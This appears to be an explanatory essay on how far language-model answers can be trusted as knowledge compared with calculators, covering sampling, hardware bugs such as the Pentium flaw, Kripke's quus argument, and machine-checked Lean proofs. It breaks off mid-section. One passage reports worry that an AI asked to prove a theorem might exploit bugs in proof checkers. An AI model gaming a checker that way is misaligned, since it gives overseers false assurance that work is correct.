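# Can language models be treated like calculators? How far their answers outside mathematics can be trusted as knowledge

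## What it means to treat a language model like a calculator

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one short piece at a time, using statistical patterns drawn from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and people now ask them questions they used to take to a reference book, a search engine or a colleague. Treating a language model like a calculator means accepting its answer without checking it or considering how the model produced it, as people do with the number on a calculator's display. This habit is nearly always harmless with pocket calculators, although they too have had faults. With language models, whether it is justified depends on the question and on how the system produced the answer.

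Take two questions: what is 17 × 24, and how many moons does Saturn have?

The product is 408. That follows from what the numerals and the multiplication sign mean, and no event can change it. A mathematical result is a statement that follows from stated axioms and definitions, so it stays true once somebody has proved it. The count of Saturn's confirmed moons, by contrast, has changed over time. DLR's *Saturn's moons and rings*, which the German Aerospace Center last updated on 27 October 2026, gives 293. NASA's *Saturn Moons Facts* still gave 146 in June 2026, and Cool Cosmos' *How many moons does Saturn have?*, from an educational site at the California Institute of Technology, gives 62. Each of these counts was correct at some time. An empirical claim is a statement about the world that rests on observation, and people have to revise it when the world or the evidence changes. Medicine,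 history and the news consist largely of such claims.

### The "calculator for words"

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, did much to popularize the analogy. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, Willison (2023) argued that people often make the mistake of using the models as search engines. He argued that a model is too small to retain every exact fact in its training text. LLaMA 7B, a small model of the time, fitted into a 3.9-gigabyte file. Models also generate false facts that suit the sentence. Where people disagree, a search engine lets the reader compare versions and weigh their sources, while a model may produce something like an average of them.

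Willison recommended using the models for language tasks: summarising an essay, rewriting a paragraph, extracting facts from an article, or answering a question about a text the user supplies. He advised users to paste in any particular facts they wanted the model to work with. His analogy therefore covered processing material the user already had, and he warned against relying on the model for facts. Citing the phrase as a reason to trust a chatbot about the moons of Saturn contradicts that warning.

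Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the phrase to make a different point, about how education adapts to a new tool. Ten weeks after Willison's post, he told students at Keio University in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words", as The Japan Times (2023) reported, and that teaching and examining would have to change. He repeated the comparison at Harvard in May 2024. According to Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024), he likened the alarm in schools over ChatGPT to the earlier alarm over calculators, which he considered overblown. His point about education could be entirely correct without establishing how often the tool is right.

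Most of the criticism concerns what a calculator has and a chatbot lacks. The blogger Andy Baio pointed out to Willison that a calculator always gives the same answer to the same input and a language model does not, and Willison conceded the point. Anthony Bucci, in a reply that Willison quoted in December 2023, objected that a calculator has well-defined uses and its expected behaviour is well understood, whereas a chatbot's uses are open-ended and unspecified. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, drew a similar contrast, noting that 888 ÷ 8 has one correct answer, 111, and a calculator adds nothing to it. Some of her other objections, about the labour and water that AI consumes, are serious but don't bear on whether an answer is true. Eldin Milak, a lecturer at Curtin University, defended part of the analogy in ScienceAlert, arguing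 that the models do calculate, but that they calculate how people put words together, without direct access to the things the words are about. *Is the 'Calculator for Words' analogy useful for communicating about LLMs? (2024)* takes a position between Willison's and Bucci's, concluding that the analogy works as a warning not to treat prompts as search queries but gives little positive idea of how to use a model well.

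Bucci's objection seems to me-too critics the obvious one, but it is weaker against a narrow question than against chatbots in general.

Nobody can list everything ChatGPT is expected to do. But the question "How many confirmed moons does Saturn have today?" has a right answer, and anyone can count how often a given system gives it.

*The calculator analogy* (2026), by the Oxford philosopher Cristina Voinea, Porsdam Mann and two colleagues, makes the most careful comparison. The paper is mainly about learning, and there it gives Altman some support, since four meta-analyses found that calculators and other computer tools had small to moderate, largely positive effects on pupils' mathematics. It then divides the use of any such tool into inputs, transformation and outputs. When friends split a restaurant bill, a calculator can add and divide, but a person has to decide which numbers to add,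 see that division is the right operation, and interpret the result. The calculator automates only the transformation, whereas a language model can operate at all three stages, framing the problem, working on it, and presenting the result in a fluent explanation that looks complete.

The same scheme also shows who supplies the facts, which matters more for trust than for learning. The person splitting the bill supplies every fact about the restaurant, while the person asking about Saturn supplies none. The model has to provide the number and decide what the user left unsaid, such as whether "moons" means confirmed moons and as of what date. Users who follow Willison's advice to paste in the facts do that part of the work themselves.

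### How a model produces an answer

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns incoming text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, the developer adjusts them further to make the model behave as an assistant. Anthropic lists publicly available internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models among the training materials for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each fixed set of trained weights is a model version, and one product name may refer to several versions over time.

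A language model's weights are shaped by all the pages about Saturn in its training collection, including those that give it 62 or 146 moons, and they contain no single entry for Saturn that an editor could look up and correct. Even a recent page can mix old and new information. DLR's page gives Saturn 293 moons, but just before that it still ranks Saturn behind Jupiter in number of moons, although Jupiter has 115 according to NASA JPL's *Planetary Satellite Discovery Circumstances*.

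A model's training data also ends at a date, called the training cutoff, and Anthropic warns in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that a model may lack accurate information about anything later. Claude Opus 3 has a cutoff of August 2023, when Saturn had 146 confirmed moons, so from its weights alone it could at best answer 146. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives that model's cutoff as January 2026 and its release date as 9 June 2026. From its weights alone, Fable 5 could at best answer 274, which omits the eighteen moons astronomers announced between those dates. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for its current models, but even that may help less than it seems to, because a figure only days or weeks old at the cutoff appears in few documents, while the older figures appear in thousands.

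When a user asks a question, the software assembles one long text for the model to continue. The text begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the service's operator adds, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company's website and apps start every conversation with such a prompt, which can include the current date and which the company revises from time to time. These revisions do not apply to developers who use the programming interface, so the same model may receive different instructions depending on how a person reaches it. The rest of the text is the conversation so far, including any documents the user has pasted in, followed by the question in the user's own wording.

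From this text the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, called a token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If *c* is the text so far and the answer consists of the tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *c*) = P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

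Many current models generate intermediate steps in this way before they begin the answer. Choosing each token at random according to its probability is called sampling, and it is why answers vary, as Baio observed.

Sampling can give users different answers to the same factual question. Suppose, as an invented example, that after the words "The number of confirmed moons of Saturn is" a model gives 274 a probability of 0.55, 146 a probability of 0.30 and 293 a probability of 0.15, treating each number as one token. In a hundred conversations, about fifteen users will get 293, the right answer. Developers can make the choice less random by lowering a setting called the temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 0.5 the share of 274 rises to 73 per cent and the share of 293 falls to 5 per cent. If the software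 always takes the most probable token, every user gets 274, so the model is as repeatable as a calculator but gives the wrong answer every time. Repeatability helps only where the most probable answer is also the true one. Voinea and colleagues give two grounds for trusting a calculator, that its algorithms are deterministic and that people have vetted them heavily, and the vetting is the more important of the two.

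### When the model uses a calculator

The software around a model can let it use other programs. In a web search, the model writes a query, a search engine runs it, and the software copies the results into the text before the model continues. The model can then draw on this week's page about Saturn instead of relying on what its weights retain from training. It can still make mistakes when it turns the page into an answer. In 2023, Willison found both Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard adding invented details to text that should have come entirely from their search results.

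A code tool works the same way. The model writes a line such as `17 * 24`, and an ordinary program evaluates it and returns 408 to the text. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Claude*, Anthropic introduced a test version of such tool use, including calculators, in November 2023. Without the tool, the model has to produce the answer from its weights, as it does with all its other text. In the newsletter *Normcore Tech*, Boykis contrasts the small, fixed logic inside a calculator with the enormous model behind a chatbot's answer to "2+2".

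A chatbot that sends 17 × 24 to a code tool is using a calculator, and the user can trust the multiplication accordingly. The model may still have sent the wrong calculation or copied the result incorrectly. The contrast between calculators and language models is therefore about how an answer is produced as well as what the question is about. The same arithmetic question can be answered by a vetted procedure or by sampling from the model's weights, and the display may look identical in both cases. A code tool helps much less with the number of moons Saturn has, because that depends on observation and can't be worked out by arithmetic alone.

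### Knowledge, reliability, safety and defeaters

Whether it is all right to rely on an answer depends partly on what knowledge is, and philosophers disagree about that. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five definitions and reports a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, in which the two professions preferred different ones. The paper's main question is whether a language model can know anything. Treating a model like a calculator raises the different question of whether the person reading the answer knows it. A calculator doesn't need to know that 17 × 24 is 408 for the person using it to know it.

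Knowledge, in the sense used here, is true belief that is well founded and not true by luck. In an example from Fierro and colleagues, Mary believes there are five oranges on the table because she counted them. There are five, so she knows it. The condition about luck addresses a problem that the philosopher Edmund Gettier raised in 1963. For example, John looks into a field, mistakes a dog for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from view. John has a reason for his true belief, but he doesn't know there is a sheep, because he is right only by luck. Accounts differ on what "well founded" requires, and in particular on whether a chatbot's answer is more like an instrument reading or a speaker's statement.

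A method's reliability on a given kind of question is the share of its answers that are true. A model that names the right capital for 97 out of 100 countries is 97 per cent reliable on capitals, but that figure does not measure its reliability on other kinds of question, such as how many moons a planet has.

A belief is safe if it would not easily have been false when formed the same way in slightly different circumstances. Someone who reads a stopped clock at the minute it happens to be right has a true belief but not a safe one, because looking a minute later would have misled them.

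A defeater is information that removes a person's justification for a belief, even if the belief is true. Suppose a thermometer correctly reads 21 degrees, but a visitor learns that it broke last week. The visitor no longer has a reason to believe the reading.

In the invented Saturn example, the fifteen people in a hundred who got 293 have a true belief, but the process that produced it is right only 15 per cent of the time on that question. The belief is also unsafe, because another draw would probably have produced 274 or 146. A person who asks only once can't see any of this, but if they ask again and get 274, the second answer is a defeater for the first, even though the first was correct.

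### Four reasons an answer may change

Suppose someone asks a chatbot the same question in spring and again in autumn, and gets two different answers. The difference has four possible explanations, which call for different responses.

A model's correct answer can become outdated when the world changes. The correct answer to "which club does Lionel Messi play for?" changes on the day he moves, but an answer naming his old club the day before was true when the model gave it.

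The evidence may have changed even though the facts did not. Saturn's count of confirmed moons rose from 146 to 274 on 11 March 2025 because astronomers had gathered enough repeated sightings to confirm the orbits of 128 small bodies that were already circling the planet. Space Daily's *Saturn now has at least 285 confirmed moons* (2026) points out that an older textbook was not necessarily mistaken when it went to press. That depends on its wording, because "Saturn has 146 moons" was false even in 2023, when the evidence supported it, but "Astronomers had confirmed 146 moons by the end of 2023" was true and will stay true.

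An answer can change because a definition changes. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and the number of planets in the Solar System fell from nine to eight without any new observation of how many bodies there were. Saturn's moon count could change in a similar way. Its rings contain countless particles that nobody counts as moons, but astronomers have not agreed on a minimum size for a moon. Mike Alexandersen of the Minor Planet Center, which logs such objects, told ZME Science that the boundary will probably lie between one kilometre and one metre in diameter. The eleven moons that astronomers added in March 2026 are probably only one or two kilometres wide, so a strict limit could remove some of them from the count.

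A language model's answer about Saturn's moons may also change even if Saturn, the evidence and the meaning of "moon" stay the same. The company may have replaced the model version or rewritten the system prompt, the user may have worded the question differently, or the sampling may have produced a different answer.

Once the terms of a mathematical question are fixed, its correct answer cannot change, so only a change in the answerer can produce a different answer. The terms must be fixed because a different definition can change the correct answer. Many mathematicians once counted 1 as a prime number, which gave them five primes below ten instead of today's four. Mathematicians also sometimes find a gap in a proof and withdraw a result, but they are then correcting their own reasoning, and what follows from the axioms is the same as before.

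Two people whose chatbots answer 274 and 293 cannot tell from the numbers alone which explanation applies. They would need to know at least when each person asked, which version answered, and whether it had searched the web. There is much less to find out if one calculator shows 408 for 17 × 24 and another shows 418, because either one of the devices is faulty or somebody pressed the wrong key.

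## Pocket calculators: why they are trusted and how they have erred

When two calculators disagree, the most likely cause is a typing mistake. But calculators, like language models, come in versions, and manufacturers have sold a few versions with faulty arithmetic. Two calculators that are working correctly can also give different answers to the same keystrokes. People continued to trust calculators despite these problems, and they had good reasons to.

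### The Pentium's missing table entries

Early versions of Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, sometimes made errors in division. They gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.333739068…, which is wrong from the fifth digit on. The correct quotient is 1.333820449…. Thomas Nicely, the mathematician who brought the flaw to public notice, described a simple test for it in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011). The user multiplies the processor's quotient by 3,145,727 and subtracts the product from 4,195,835. The result should be 0, but a flawed Pentium gave 256.

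The chip divided by a fast method known as SRT, which finds the quotient one base-4 digit at a time. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, sets it out. To divide *p* by *d*, start with *p*₀ = *p* and repeat the step

*p*ₖ₊₁ = 4(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ*d*),

where each digit *q*ₖ is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The quotient is *q*₀ + *q*₁/4 + *q*₂/16 + …. Negative digits let a later step make up for a digit that was slightly too large, so 1.875 ÷ 1 can come out as 2 − 1/4 + 2/16. The chip looked up each digit in a table of 2,048 entries, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0 instead. SRT can't recover from a mistake of that size. If a 0 replaced the final 2 in the example, all the later digits together could add at most 1/24, which is too little to make up the missing 2/16.

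A random division used one of the five entries only about once in nine billion times. Intel blamed a script that had left entries out when loading the table. Ken Shirriff (2024) doubts this in *Intel's $475 million error*. He read the table off the silicon under a microscope and found sixteen missing entries, eleven of them harmless, in a pattern that suggests a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table ends.

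Nicely found the flaw while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. On 4 October 1994 he noticed that the results from a Pentium and an older Intel 486 differed by far more than rounding could explain. He traced the difference to a single pair of primes near 824 billion and then ruled out other causes. The error persisted in another programming language and in a spreadsheet, so his compiler was not the cause. It also appeared on a second Pentium with a different motherboard and on a third on display in an office-supply shop.

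Intel had already found the flaw in its own tests that spring or summer and quietly corrected the design. When the press took up the story in November, the company offered replacements only to customers who could persuade it that they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. About a week later Intel agreed to replace every flawed chip, at a cost of $475 million.

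Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the Pentium's division error once in 27,000 years, while IBM's analysis suggested that it could affect customers every few days. Nicely and Shirriff largely agree with Intel. Nicely estimated that a wrong result on a Pentium was between a thousand and a million times more likely to come from faulty software than from the chip.

### Excel's display

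In September 2007, users of Microsoft's spreadsheet program Excel 2007 noticed that it displayed 850 × 77.1 as 100,000. Excel had calculated the correct answer, 65,535, but the routine that turns a stored number into digits on the screen was faulty. Joel Spolsky, who had once worked on Excel, showed in Joel on Software's *Explaining the Excel Bug* (2007) that the stored result was correct by adding 2 to it, which gave 65,537. The routine failed for only twelve of the roughly 18 quintillion (2⁶⁴) patterns that a stored number can take.

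Spolsky guessed that most of Microsoft's automatic tests of arithmetic read the stored values, which were correct. He assumed that the company also tested the display, but thought those tests unlikely to hit any of the twelve faulty cases. According to Microsoft, versions before Excel 2007 did not have the fault. Outsiders could also examine the program, and Chris Lomont traced the faulty routine by disassembling the code, as he described in *Excel 2007 Bug*. Microsoft's correction, announced in *Fix for issue in Excel 2007 involving calculation of numbers around 65,535* (2007), is dated 9 October, less than three weeks after the first reports.

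*Microsoft Excel Fails Math Test* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2007) reported that Excel correctly calculated 16,383.75 × 4, which is also 65,535. Computers usually store fractions in binary, where 0.75 is exactly 1/2 + 1/4. But 77.1 has no finite binary form, just as 1/3 has no finite decimal form, so the computer stores a number very close to it. Multiplying that number by 850 gives a result slightly below 65,535, and that result was one of the twelve values that Excel displayed wrongly.

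### Rounding that the standard predicts

Small deviations of this kind are normal. In the programming language Python, `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004. Python documentation's *Floating Point Arithmetic* explains that most decimal fractions have no exact binary equivalent. The usual format keeps 53 binary digits, so it stores 0.1 and 0.2 as slightly larger numbers. Their sum falls exactly halfway between two numbers that the format can hold, roughly 0.29999999999999999 and 0.30000000000000004. The usual rule for ties is to choose the number whose last binary digit is 0, which here is the larger one.

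That rule is part of IEEE 754, the standard for this kind of arithmetic since 1985. IEEE's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2019) states that the standard is meant to make a computation give the same result in hardware, software or a mixture of the two. It adds that, for the operations it specifies, the input, the sequence of operations and the format of the result determine the answer uniquely. So 0.30000000000000004 is the result the standard requires, not a malfunction. A machine that rounded this sum down, but otherwise followed the usual rule, would come closer to 0.3 but violate the standard.

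The standard therefore separates rounding from error, even when both leave an answer slightly off. In his introduction to Coe's article *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Andrew Schulman describes trying a division that the flawed Pentium got wrong on an eight-digit calculator that came free with a $19.95 electronic thesaurus. It gave 1.3338204. Multiplying that by the divisor gave 4,195,834.8, which is 0.2 too low because the calculator had run out of digits. The result on his $3,000 Pentium was 256 too low, although the chip had more than enough digits.

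### One expression, two answers

Calculators that are working properly can give different answers to the same expression. In a forum post titled *Casio anomaly or gremlin or bug*, Agajanian (2017) reported that a Casio fx-115ES Plus gave 1 for 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2), while calculators from Texas Instruments, Sharp and Hewlett-Packard gave 9.

Manufacturers disagree about how to evaluate 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2), which has no multiplication sign between the 2 and the bracket. Casio's calculators treat 2(1 + 2) as a unit, so they divide 6 by 6 and get 1. Texas Instruments' *Order of Operations* gives multiplication and division equal priority on the TI-30X Plus MathPrint, whether or not the multiplication sign is written. That calculator therefore works from left to right, dividing 6 by 2 to get 3, then multiplying by 3 to get 9.

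Texas Instruments has even changed its own rule for implied multiplication. According to *Implied Multiplication Versus Explicit Multiplication on TI Graphing Calculators*, the TI-82 and several other early models evaluate 1/2X as 1/(2X), while the TI-83 family and later models evaluate it as (1/2)X. If X is 4, the same expression gives 0.125 on a TI-82 and 2 on a TI-83.

Both answers are arithmetically correct, each for a different reading of an ambiguous expression. The remedy is to show the user which reading the calculator used. Casio's *Basic Input Rules* explains that the calculator inserts the missing parentheses when it evaluates the expression, so the user sees 6 ÷ (2(1 + 2)).

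### What makes an output an error

Examining the two machines alone would not reveal that the Pentium's quotient was an error and Casio's 1 was not. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained why in the 1980s, while arguing against functionalism, the theory that mental states, like programs, are defined by what they do.

Kripke invented a function called quus. In the version in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, *x* quus *y* equals *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and otherwise it equals 5. So 68 quus 57 is 5 rather than 125. Kripke used quus to ask what makes it true that a person who has only ever added small numbers means plus rather than quus. Conscience and Consciousness' *Can Calculators Add?* (2021) raises the same question about a cheap calculator that cannot handle numbers above 100. Everything the calculator does fits both plus and a version of quus that differs from plus only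 above 100.

In a 1984 lecture, Kripke argued that a machine can malfunction only relative to a particular program. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs the lecture from a transcript. The argument answers the obvious reply that the calculator would go on adding correctly if it had more memory and never broke down. To say that a machine has broken down is to say that it isn't doing what it is supposed to do, and physics has no notion of what a thing is supposed to do. People overlook the need for a program because calculators have designers, whose intentions supply it. If an unknown device fell from the sky, nobody could tell its faults from its normal operation by inspecting it.

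The flawed Pentium chip is a good test of the argument. Tim Coe, a chip designer, used a list of 23 numbers whose reciprocals the chip got wrong to work out how it divided. He had no Pentium, but he predicted that it would get 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 wrong and confirmed this at a computer shop. His model of the chip reproduced its wrong quotients as well as its right ones. Judged against that model, the chip worked exactly as it should, but it was still faulty because Intel sold it to do division.

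One critic of Kripke's argument, Stabler (1987), argued in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the standard account of physical computation can be used to identify which function a system computes without circular reasoning. If Stabler is right, the case against functionalism is weaker, but this makes little difference to somebody buying a calculator, because the wiring could not determine that the buyer wanted plus, even if it determined that the machine computes quus.

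### Which conditions a language model meets

Few people who use a calculator have read IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, or checked a quotient by multiplying it back. Their trust is still reasonable, because other people have defined what counts as an error, the same input gives the same output, and anyone who doubts a result can check it by an independent method. When somebody finds a fault, engineers can describe it exactly and the maker can correct it for everyone. Correction by the maker is the least reliable of these safeguards. Intel kept quiet for months about a division fault in its Pentium chip, and agreed to replace every faulty chip only after a customer had published the fault and IBM had stopped shipping computers that contained it.

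A language model can run its program perfectly and still give a false answer. In the invented example about Saturn, the model had not malfunctioned when it answered 146 in about thirty conversations out of a hundred, because its weights gave that number a probability of 0.30. The answer was wrong because it did not match astronomers' current list of moons, which is not part of the model. Users can check a chatbot's answers against an outside standard where one exists, but nobody has written one that settles much of what people ask, such as whether a historian has been fair to Napoleon.

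Chatbots also usually lack repeatability, because their answers are sampled. The flawed Pentium gave the same wrong quotient every time, which didn't help anyone who relied on it but made the fault easy to find and hard to deny. Shirriff contrasts it with some early Intel 386 processors, which multiplied wrongly only at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and speed. A chatbot's false answers are more like the 386's, because when a user reports one, the company may ask the same question and get the right answer.

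Many factual questions can be checked independently, but rarely as easily as a division can be checked by multiplying back. In mathematics, proof assistants can check a finished proof however the author came by it. To check a moon count, the user has to consult the astronomers' list, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save. Asking a second chatbot is quicker, but its answer may not be independent of the first. Nicely had the same problem when he computed his reciprocals by a second method. It used whole-number arithmetic, but some of the code still relied on the processor's floating-point unit, so its results were also wrong, though by less. Similarly, two chatbots can agree on a count of 146 moons because both learned the number from the same web pages.

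Calculating machines and language models differ most in how their errors can be corrected. Coe and a colleague, Tang, proved that the Pentium could fail only if the divisor had six consecutive ones at a particular place in its binary form, and Edelman later gave a new proof. News of the flaw gave owners of the chip reason to doubt those divisions but no others, so they could go on trusting nearly everything it calculated. One false answer from a chatbot doesn't show which of its other answers might be wrong. The model also has no table entry for the developer to fill in, and training a new version may also change answers that were right.

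## Machine-written proofs that a program can check

A language model can make up a step in a proof as easily as a detail about Napoleon. In mathematics, though, another program can check every step, and a correct proof establishes its conclusion no matter who or what wrote it. People argued about proofs that depend on machines long before language models existed, mostly over a problem about colouring maps.

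### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof in 1879. He used the fact that every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours. He removed that country, supposed that four colours were enough for the smaller map, and then put the country back. If its neighbours used only three colours, the fourth was free for it.

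If the neighbours use all four colours, Kempe freed one by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. Suppose a country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. One chain consists of the red neighbour and every country that can be reached from it through red and green countries only. If this chain does not include the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it makes red available. If it does, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow along the chain that starts at the blue neighbour makes blue available.

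When a country had five neighbours, Kempe's proof sometimes needed two swaps at once. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which the two swaps together gave bordering countries the same colour. Mathematicians had accepted the proof for eleven years, but its result was now a conjecture again. Heawood did show that Kempe's method still proves that five colours are always enough.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 with about 1,200 hours of computer time. They showed that every map that might need a fifth colour must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list, which had 1,482 entries in the published version. They then used the computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so no such map exists.

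The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT" (the four colour theorem). Tanswell and Berg set out his argument in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*. Tymoczko held that a computer experiment had filled a gap in the reasoning, so people knew the theorem partly from experience, as they know results in physics. He thought a proper proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a rational person could understand and verify it as a whole.

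Detlefsen and Luker replied in 1980 that many traditional proofs also depend on the empirical assumption that people did the calculations correctly. Requiring proofs to be surveyable would also exclude some that rely little on computers. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages by many authors. Tanswell and Berg point out that no individual can survey it, and that even mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors, though small ones that experts could easily fix.

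Tyler Burge gave a different reply in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), arguing that a person may accept an intelligible message that presents something as true unless there is a reason to doubt it, and that this can apply to a computer's message too. Seeing the printout gives the person access to the result but is not part of the evidence for it. Similarly, a mathematician at step ninety of a long proof relies on remembering step ten without using that memory as a premise. On this account, a person can know the four-colour theorem a priori (without evidence from experience), even though its proof relied on a computer. News of a programming error would still defeat the justification.

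In 2005, Georges Gonthier removed most of the practical worry about programming errors in the proof of the four-color theorem by completing a formal version in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. Coq checked both the reasoning done by hand and the treatment of the cases. Anyone who still doubts the theorem has to doubt a general-purpose checker that mathematicians have also used for many other results.

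So mathematicians accepted the theorem, withdrew their acceptance after Heawood showed in 1890 that nobody yet had a good reason to believe it, and accepted it again with reservations that later faded. Four colours were enough throughout, because the theorem's truth depends only on what "map", "border" and "colour" mean in the statement. People's acceptance of a result can change because it depends on what they have checked.

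### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can cite, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

A Lean theorem has a formal statement, which fixes exactly what is to be proved, and a proof term, an expression that records how the conclusion follows. Here is a complete one:

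```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The letters `p` and `q` stand for any two statements, and `h` for a proof that both are true. The statement to prove, "q and p", comes after the last single colon. The proof term comes after `:=`. The angle brackets join `h.2`, the half of `h` that proves q, to `h.1`, the half that proves p.

The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, works out what the proof term proves and compares it with the formal statement. Here the term proves "q and p", so the kernel accepts it. If the author had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the term would have proved "p and q", and Lean would have rejected the proof.

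Lean accepts `17 * 24 = 408` with the one-word proof `rfl`, which means that both sides have the same value, because the kernel can calculate the left side and get 408. It rejects the same proof of `17 * 24 = 418`. A language model that multiplies using only its weights has no such check on its answer.

People and AI systems write short commands, from which Lean builds the long proof term that nobody writes by hand. The commands can be guesses, because the kernel checks only the resulting term. A writer can also leave a gap in the proof with `sorry`, but Lean then lists it among the theorem's assumptions. An ordinary Lean proof depends on nothing beyond three standard axioms.

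Until recently, writing proofs that a program can check took too much labour for most mathematics. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, reports that the formal version took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that AI had written in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers.

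### Unique games and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each of many variables takes one of *k* labels. Each constraint links two variables so that choosing a label for one leaves exactly one permitted label for the other. The conjecture is that for any small number ε there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to tell games in which some labelling satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no labelling satisfies more than ε of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. It follows that for many practical optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find approximations even slightly better than those a standard method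 gives.

OpenAI published the proof with a Lean certificate, so a formal version was available before anyone understood the argument. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) described what happened when his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, first tried to read it. She had worked on the conjecture for years, but she found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and its central construction was completely new to her. She had never doubted that the conjecture was true, although many of her colleagues had.

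The Riemann hypothesis shows in more detail what a formal check involves. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on one line in the complex plane. If they do, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran past 250,000 pages, and that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself.

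A day later the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, including Lean's kernel, accepted every step. Alpöge's code also proves a generalized version, but only for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

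The communities used several checkers because a kernel can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that there was a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless asked to. His answer was `con-leche`, a checker that comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. Other checkers that accepted the Riemann proof were written separately and in different programming languages. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than Nicely's second calculation of his prime sums, which still used the faulty part of the same Pentium.

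On the day Alpöge released his draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil posted another, which Alessandro Masullo had written himself in 940 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in Masullo's proof (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Someone who preferred proofs written by people would therefore have favoured the wrong one.

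Some mathematicians now trust AI proofs on the companies' record, without waiting for a check. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that by late November he assumed any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless he learned otherwise. This is a reasonable bet on reliability, but the companies' record is a weaker reason for trust than a formal check. OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean version. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs within four days, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics.

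### Nine quarters

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices the way students learn takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81 operations. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the lowest power of *n* that methods can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be less than 2, because the answer alone has *n*² entries.

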